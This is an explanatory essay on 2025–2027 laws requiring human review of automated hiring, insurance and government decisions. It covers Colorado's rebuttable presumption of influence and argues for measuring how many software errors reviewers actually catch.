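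The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, if software ranks, scores or recommends a candidate and the employer sees the result before deciding, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided, such as their independent analysis of substantial other information, enough time to do it, and the necessary expertise and authority. Decisions that went against the software also count as evidence.

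In one of the rules' examples, a manager sees the scores but also reads work samples and interviews every candidate. That manager can probably rebut the presumption if there is evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the first name on a ranked list can't.

Speed records are therefore relevant evidence. If the log shows that a recruiter rejected 300 applicants in an hour, the employer will struggle to prove that the recruiter had time to analyse each one independently. But an employer could satisfy every item on the list without showing that its recruiters ever notice a wrong score. And because past disagreement with the software counts in the employer's favour, overturning a few decisions at random could make its recruiters look independent.

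When the law covers a decision, the employer must give a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days. If the candidate asks for human review, the employer has ten days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, in which AI "may not assist". The law firm Seyfarth described the August draft's version of this review as a staffed, documented process with an independent reviewer where feasible. These requirements should make the second review more thorough than the first, but only for candidates who request it.

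Candidates may learn little from the explanation about the quality of the first review. The August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the explanation to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one example, a landlord discloses that software scores applicants to set their deposits and that an employee reviews the score. The landlord doesn't disclose how long the employee spends reviewing a score or how often the employee changes a deposit.

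Staney wrote in early December that the adopted rules were not yet final. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI has also put enforcement on hold. According to the National Law Review, a federal court granted the stay in April 2026, before the earlier law was replaced, at the joint request of xAI and the Attorney General. Staney reports that the stay will last until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Organisations will then have 60 days to correct a violation, and only the Attorney General can bring a case.

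Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked that businesses have at least 12 months to comply after publication of the final rules, or staged deadlines. The Attorney General had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise is not binding and that nobody had calculated what compliance would cost. The objection about cost is reasonable, because time for a proper review is probably one of the main costs, and an employer can't budget for it without knowing how many minutes the Attorney General will consider enough.

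California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover software only if a business uses its output without "human involvement". For a review to qualify, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. As in Colorado, an organisation therefore has a reason to document its review well, whether or not the review catches errors.

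State laws on insurers' use of AI mostly specify who must decide. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision that care is not medically necessary. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review such refusals individually and use independent medical judgement. California also requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically to improve its accuracy, but it sets no accuracy target and doesn't require insurers to measure how often clinicians miss the software's errors. Congress was considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), so federal rules may follow.

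| Rule | Applies from | What it requires of human review | Accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Human intervention on request in some cases | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | August 2026 as passed, with later dates proposed | People able to understand, override and stop the system | For the software, under Article 15 |
| ICO audit toolkit | Current guidance | Qualified, independent reviewers with manageable caseloads | Targets and tolerances, mainly for the software |
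| Colorado rules | January 2027, enforcement on hold | Time, expertise, authority and independent analysis | None on the list of evidence |
| California privacy regulations | January 2027 | Knowledge, analysis and authority | None in the test of human involvement |
| California law on health insurers | January 2025 | A qualified clinician decides medical necessity | Periodic review of the software, with no set target |
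| Arizona law on health insurers | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each refusal | None |

None of these tests depends on the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch. A practical argument for this is that a firm that hires ten people a year can show that a competent manager read the applications, but it has far too few cases to estimate a detection rate. The argument doesn't apply to a large insurer, which could re-review several hundred refusals a month at modest cost.

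### Whether required review makes bad systems look safe

Green, who surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms, argues that laws requiring human review can do harm even when organisations obey them. Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining the term.

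Green first argues that people are poor at the job these policies give them. They defer to wrong advice, and when they override software, they often make the decision worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions, for example, frequently detained defendants whom a risk score had recommended for release. Green accepts that better design may help and that there are exceptions, including child welfare workers in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

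An ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it can lead people to accept a bad system. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had serious doubts about a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, but it let judges use the scores in sentencing because they kept their discretion. Green thinks the court should have examined whether the program was good enough to use at all. The EDPS makes a similar point about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

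Requiring human review can also shift blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the companies behind the software blamed its users. Yet senior officials had chosen the system, and the chief admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

A simple calculation supports Green here. If 96 of every 100 matches are wrong and investigators catch 90% of those, they still approve about ten wrong matches and at most four right ones. About 70% of the approved matches are wrong, even though these investigators outperform most reviewers in the studies described earlier.

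Measuring the review answers part of Green's objection to oversight policies. Green complains that they have no clear measure of success, but where a reliable reference decision exists, an agency can measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many remain. It then can't simply claim that a human check makes the software safe. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. A trial with seeded cases and blind re-review could supply some of that evidence.

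Measurement is less help with decisions such as sentencing, where people disagree about the right answer as well as the facts. It also can't settle whether police should use facial recognition, since an accurate system may still violate people's rights. A low detection rate could become another way to blame reviewers for the effects of a two-minute allowance that their managers set. Publishing the rate beside the allowance, with the name of whoever approved the allowance, would make it harder to shift the blame.

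An agency will be restrained by its figures only if it commits to acting on them. Suppose it promises that no more than 1% of its decisions will remain wrong after review. If its software is wrong in 4% of cases, reviewers must catch at least 75% of the errors, which takes about 5.5 minutes per case on the example's curve. If the agency can't pay for that time, it has to improve the software or stop using it.
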